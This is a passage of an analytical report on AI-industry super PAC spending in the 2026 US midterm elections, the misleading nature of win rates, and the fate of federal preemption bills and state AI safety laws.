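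The network may also have been saving money for later. In July, when the lead committee alone held $31.5 million, Axios suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead, but it never came. Greg Brockman had by then decided not to give again, so the network could not count on replacing whatever it spent. Before the election, a Public First spokesperson said, "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." That was only partly true, since a16z had paid everything it had reportedly pledged.

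These explanations are compatible. The preference for likely winners best explains where the money went, and the wish to keep a reserve best explains why the total was so small. Both networks also have a reason to hold back in close general elections, which can decide which party controls a chamber. A group that needs votes from both parties makes enemies by joining in, whereas in a primary it can choose between two members of the same party. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment on its strategy.

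### South Carolina and the other close races

Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina was the only competitive general election in which the network spent heavily. She had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". American Mission and Building the Future spent $5.2 million supporting her, according to Citation Needed's count in early December.

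Totals published the day after the election were lower. White put the AI industry's support for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Sataua (2026) put it at $4.8 million in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Late filings may explain why the December figure is higher, but not why the two earlier figures differ. All three cover the whole election cycle, and much of the money was probably spent on Graham's primary runoff.

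Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. A group supporting Democratic Senate candidates ran an advertisement saying data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" to avoid regulation. The claim was imprecise, since the money came from super PACs funded mainly by a16z and the Brockmans, but it was easy to understand and had some basis in the network's spending.

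A *New York Times*/Siena poll published on 28 October had the two candidates tied at 48%. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%, in a state that normally elects Republicans.

The table shows four of the closer November races in which the network supported a candidate at some point in the election cycle. The vote shares for Montana and North Carolina are from the day after the election, before the count was complete.

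| Candidate | Race | Network's spending in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | $590,428 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | $509,000, in her primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

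The network helped Buckhout win the Republican nomination but did not support her in the general election. The Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the autumn, more than the network had spent for her in the spring.

In Florida the two AI networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican super PAC spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, more than three times what Think Big spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost. Moskowitz, though, was already in Congress and was running as a Democrat in a good year for the party.

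Many of the network's other candidates faced little risk of losing in November. Ritchie Torres, for example, won re-election in a New York seat that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had spent $2.84 million supporting him, all but $5,000 of it on his primary, according to White's *Election results*.

### A Democratic Congress

Democrats won control of Congress from Republicans, who had held majorities in both chambers. The summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories to anger over data centres and says pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into wins.

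Voters showed their anger at data centres the same day by opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Stan reports. It is harder to judge how far that anger decided elections to Congress. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns would not have chosen this one unless it worked. That is decent evidence that the message did well in testing, but it does not separate the effect of data centres from everything else that hurt Republicans in 2026. Andrews herself told Newsweek that voters wanted a senator who would lower costs, end the war and fix health care, as well as stand up to data centres.

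Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where White's account of the results records no money from the Leading the Future network. Party explains the results better than AI policy does, because Republicans lost whichever AI network had helped them. Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost with Leading the Future's support. Public First had backed Singer and Rhett Marques, who lost a House race in Alabama, and had spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, who lost his seat in Colorado. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First had supported in his primary, was the only winner among these seven Republicans.

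The results were more mixed than Public First suggested when it called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The candidate Leading the Future spent the most on lost, but so did several of Public First's own candidates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White found that neither the AI nor the crypto industry conceded defeat after the vote, and that the closest either came to celebrating was when Fairshake reported its success rate.

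The change in control hurt Leading the Future's position more directly. Of the $37.6 million in spending it had recorded for the cycle by early December, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.6 million supported Democrats, and $8.2 million opposed Bores. Half of its spending had therefore supported the party that was about to become the minority.

Newsweek's scorecard of members' AI positions suggests that the new majority will be less friendly to data centres. On a scale from one (sceptic) to five (booster), congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on that issue and Democrats 1.97. The scorecard's findings on AI as a whole were more mixed. A member who opposes a data centre at home may still prefer one national law on AI safety to fifty state laws. Think Big had also helped several Democrats win their primaries, and those members were now more useful to a16z than they would have been in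 the minority.

### How a win rate can mislead

Fairshake told a cryptocurrency newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races where it spent money, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts the safe races separately, which makes that record look very different.

White's tracker uses forecasters' ratings. It calls a race competitive if they rate it a toss-up or as only leaning towards one side. If they rate it likely or solid for one side, the tracker treats money for that side as a bet on the favourite. Fairshake won 74 out of 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 out of 18 that were competitive. (These add up to 84 of 92, slightly different from Fairshake's own count.)

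A group that backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to choose a candidate in each of the other 18 races would expect to win 74 + 9 = 83 races out of 92, a success rate of 90%. Fairshake's rate was 91% on White's figures. The success rate depends almost entirely on how many safe races a group enters, so a group can raise it by writing a few more small cheques to candidates who are going to win anyway.

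A 50% win rate is a high standard for primaries, since many have more than two serious candidates. Fairshake did better in primaries than in competitive general elections, where it lost three out of four. One of those losses was the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won despite $64 million in spending by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's record also looks worse when measured by money instead of races, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

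Leading the Future's record is similar on a smaller scale. The network spent money in 50 federal races, and at least four of its candidates lost: Jesse Jackson Jr. in the Illinois primary, and Graham, Flint and Buckhout in November. It therefore got the result it wanted in at most 46 of the 50 races, which is also 92%.

| Group | Races | Wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, favourites | 74 | 74 | 100% |
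| Fairshake, competitive races | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Leading the Future network, all federal races | 50 | At most 46 | At most 92% |
| Leading the Future network, the four November races above | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The last line depends on how two races are counted. Buckhout won the primary in which the network supported her, so one could count that money as well spent and blame her later defeat on something else. On the other hand, Florida's 25th District was not on White's list of competitive races, and without Moskowitz the network has no win among the four. There are too few races to tell whether the network chose candidates badly or had an unlucky year.

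The network spent about $7.7 million on the four losing candidates, a fifth of its spending on federal races. The $8.2 million it spent against Bores technically counts as a success because he lost, even though the winner had co-sponsored the same AI law. If that spending is also counted as a failure, the share spent on failures rises to about 42%.

Some of the most quoted figures from election night are of almost no use for judging a16z's AI money. White wrote that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Only one of those nine losses, in South Carolina, involved the Leading the Future network. Cryptocurrency groups, Public First or a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future had spent the money in the other eight. White's $250 million total also combines the two industries, and AI super PACs of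 all kinds spent $79 million of it.

### What campaign advertising can change

Win rates cannot measure the advertising's effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have fared without it. In field experiments, researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts and comparing them with voters it did not contact.

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people chose in general elections was zero. By November most voters know which party they prefer and can choose largely by the party labels on the ballot. Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries, where the candidates share a party label and many are little known. Contact early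 in a general election campaign also had some effect, but the effect faded before the vote.

Most of these experiments tested visits, calls and letters, so they are weaker evidence about television, on which the super PACs spent much of their money. In an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily the incumbent advertised in different parts of the state. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect disappeared quickly. Even if the average effect of campaigning is zero, some campaigns may change minds, and a small effect could matter in a race as close as North Carolina's 1st.

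On this evidence the network was right to spend most of its money in primaries, and $5 million was unlikely to save Graham. It probably did not cost her the seat either, because the attack on her as "Data Center Darline" was also general election advertising, and the same research gives reason to doubt that it moved many votes. Andrews could also have used Graham's stated support for data centres against her even if the network had stayed out.

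### What would have happened without the February gift?

The network finished the election with a little over $20 million unspent, equal to about four-fifths of a16z's $25 million February gift. Without that gift, and with all other contributions and spending unchanged, it would have ended just under $5 million short. Its other money, including a16z's own first gift, would have covered the rest of its campaign.

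The missing $5 million is roughly equal to the network's spending on Graham, or to half of its general election budget. Cutting either would have changed few results, if any, because Graham lost and most of the other autumn money went to safe seats.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- No other donor would have replaced the money. This is plausible, since no disclosed donor made up for the $25 million that the Brockmans withheld.
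- The closing balance belongs to the super PACs, which can move money among themselves, and excludes the nonprofit Build American AI.
- The network would have spent at the same rate with a much smaller reserve. This is the weakest assumption. With only about $6.5 million left at the end of June, the lead committee's managers might have cut back during the primaries to avoid running out. The gift may therefore have supported more than $5 million of spending.

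The calculation also leaves out the interest that the gift earned, probably a few hundred thousand dollars, which would make the shortfall slightly larger.

This calculation covers only the second gift. Without either gift from a16z, the network would have been almost $30 million short, about half of what its super PACs spent. The first $25 million helped create a national campaign, and the second mostly increased the network's bank balance.

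Leading the Future may have kept a large balance deliberately, because the method it copied from Fairshake works partly through money that a super PAC never spends. Campaign Legal Center fears that such money can keep people from running for office. If the reserve did that, or discouraged AI bills, the effect would not appear in any list of expenditures, and there is no good way to count the candidates who never ran or the bills that nobody introduced.

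The network's restraint after June gives some reason to doubt that its threat was strong. Candidates in more than 130 races also criticised the technology industry in public. But most of them were Democrats trying to beat Republicans, and the threat was always more serious for a sitting member who might face a well-funded primary challenger.

That threat continued after the election because a super PAC may keep its money from one election to the next. The unspent part of a16z's gift would still be available for the 2028 primaries.

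## What Congress and the states did on AI rules in 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed the donors' main aim, a national law overriding state AI laws. The most serious attempt, a House bill from a Republican and a Democrat, would have blocked some state laws but also put substantial duties on the largest AI developers. After the election, the bill's Democratic sponsor proposed changing it so that stricter state laws would survive. During the year, Illinois passed an AI safety law and Colorado weakened an older AI law.

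### What the administration tried without Congress

The December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

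On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress never said so, for instance because nobody could obey both. But a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and judges may read it differently.

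The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since the executive order. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

The administration was also reluctant to regulate the companies itself. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a 2 June executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation and expressly rejected mandatory licensing. This reluctance made a deal in Congress harder, because Democrats wanted federal requirements for the companies in return for giving up state laws.

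### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June they published a discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Its most disputed feature was a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

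The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sets out the exchange. Large developers of the most advanced models would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess whether their plans reduced the risks enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system, and its authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

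In return, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. They could still regulate how people and companies use AI, and the draft preserved general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and product liability.

Trahan's office gave two California laws as examples of what the draft would preempt. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. SB 942, which the draft would override only in part, requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The office said the draft would "federalize" three state laws on the safety of advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three. The two descriptions are compatible, since a state would lose its own law but its attorney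 general could enforce similar federal duties.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support the draft on the day it came out, writing that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

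Republican leaders were not enthusiastic either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for an AI bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

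Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, and each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
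| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding that such a risk was imminent. A final order would last 90 days,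 and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

These penalties are heavier than those in the RAISE Act, the state law that made Alex Bores a target. The RAISE Act caps fines at $3 million, even for repeat violations, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke the federal rules for eleven days could owe more than the $10 million that Bores originally wanted for a first violation.

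The new bill would override less than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws, because the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute it is aimed at. AB 2013 would probably stand because it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk.

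It is less clear how long the preemption would last. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) put it at three years, which matches the June draft, but the July summary includes no expiry date.

The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement also carried by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had argued that Bores benefited from the attacks on him, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the loss of a channel for whistleblowers.

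LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors by September. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on one of its subcommittees, but neither had a leadership role on the committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won a majority in the House, Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption". Under this approach, a federal law overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. If the federal law gave developers a week to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A company would still have to check the rules in every state where it did business. The donors wanted preemption mainly to end these state-by-state checks, so a floor would do little for them.

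### How the bills compare with what a16z asked for

a16z accepts laws against the misuse of AI but opposes limits on how companies build it, and in 2025 it had asked the Trump administration for a federal law overriding state rules on model development. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, has advertised for the same goal in broader terms, as federal instead of state regulation.

The June draft would have preempted state laws on developing models and preserved state laws on using them. This division was almost the same as the one in the firm's stated position. The ten-year moratorium of 2025 was further from that position because it would also have blocked state laws against misuse.

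Both versions went against what the firm had argued on federal duties. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, the California bill that a16z helped to defeat in 2024. It would also let a government official halt a model's development by emergency order. The firm could take some comfort that these orders are the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and that developers could challenge them in court.

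The July revision also removed some of the help for startups. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it applies to new companies as well as Google, which Trahan's office gave as a reason to preempt it. The law was a good example of the problem a16z had complained about since 2023. The RAISE Act, which the July bill would still override, covers only the largest developers. Startups would keep one benefit, because no state could later extend the same kind of safety duties to smaller companies. But most of the immediate savings would go to the large companies that a16z accuses of using regulation against their rivals, including OpenAI, in which the firm owns shares.

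### Why the bills stalled

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

That month, AI companies gave dire warnings about the national security risks of their most advanced models. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way for them to do it. President Trump called the concern a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police".

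In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released it. Ted Cruz, who had tried to save the 2025 moratorium, was also involved and said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Roll Call concluded that no bill seemed to have enough support. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

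Preemption needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats such as Cantwell wanted strong federal rules first. Trump and Johnson, the industry's strongest allies, removed the most likely basis for a deal by telling Republicans that no such rules were needed. Leading the Future could help elect members who favoured a "national framework", but electing them would not settle what the framework should require.

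The annual defence bill is another route to preempting state AI laws, because Congress passes one every year and members try to attach other measures to it. Republicans considered adding preemption to it in November 2025, but the leaders of the Armed Services committees were wary, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). The AI provision that drew attention in 2026 was an attempt to exempt AI companies from some competition law (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), which would not by itself override state AI safety rules. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast expected the preemption fight to move to the new House in January.

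The Democrats' own position was still unsettled. Ted Lieu, who helps lead their AI commission, had promised a plan by the end of the year. The party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, even though the commission had rejected her draft. Whatever they agree on will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A floor would also require someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, and companies would probably take that question to court.

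### What the states did

Within a year of Leading the Future's launch, three of the four states where it first planned to campaign had passed laws on the safety of advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in late 2025. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Republican states were also legislating on AI. Built In, a technology news site, lists the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and SB 53 among the most notable state AI laws of 2025. Both took effect at the start of 2026.

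The industry failed to stop these states from regulating advanced AI but helped keep the rules fairly light. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 and does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. New York's governor softened the RAISE Act before signing it. The industry achieved this before a16z's February gift, so the gift cannot explain it.

Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

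The lawsuits explain Colorado's retreat more directly than election spending does. The December executive order had directed the Justice Department to bring such cases, and critics such as Tyler Johnston say a16z pushed for the order. If they are right, the firm may have influenced Colorado through the White House. Its $25 million gift would not have been part of that influence, because it came two months after the order and went to a group that works on elections.

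### Did the money change legislators' positions?

Neither chamber had voted on the Obernolte–Trahan proposals by late September, so no roll call shows whether members the network helped were more likely to support preemption. The best available evidence comes from two of the five House Democrats the network had endorsed by April.

Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey was one of the three leaders of the AI commission that rejected the June draft. The network's endorsement therefore did not guarantee support, even for preemption that would expire after three years. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, however, became a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

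Subramanyam sponsored the bill after Leading the Future endorsed him, but that does not show that the endorsement led him to do so. Leading the Future says it chooses candidates for their commitment to a national framework, so it may have endorsed him because he already leaned toward one. The bill he sponsored was also narrower than the draft that Gottheimer's commission had opposed, and it had won over outside groups that took no part in the network's campaign.

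Trahan gave a different reason for working with Obernolte. According to the Institute for Law & AI, she wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, had motivated her. Her explanation doesn't rule out the influence of campaign money, since politicians rarely say that it changed their minds. But she had an obvious policy reason to act, and the bill she negotiated contained duties that a16z had spent years arguing against.

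Republican support for preemption is even harder to attribute to the super PAC. House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into their tax bill before Leading the Future existed. The White House was pressing for a national standard in 2026, and IAPP mentions rumours that the White House had worked with Obernolte on his priorities. The firm's earlier lobbying may have helped form these views, but the February gift came too late to create them.

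According to Roll Call, growing public anxiety about jobs, communities and the environment led to both Trahan's compromise and more sweeping proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half of the major AI companies. This anxiety gave members of both parties a reason to regulate AI that was unrelated to who paid for their advertisements.

The best-documented influence on the bill's text favoured critics of its preemption of state laws. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption after weeks of comments from outside groups, and Public Knowledge went from opposing the bill to supporting it. The proposal to protect stricter state laws came in November, after the Democrats' victory gave Trahan more bargaining power. However, unions and members of her own party had been objecting to the preemption since June.
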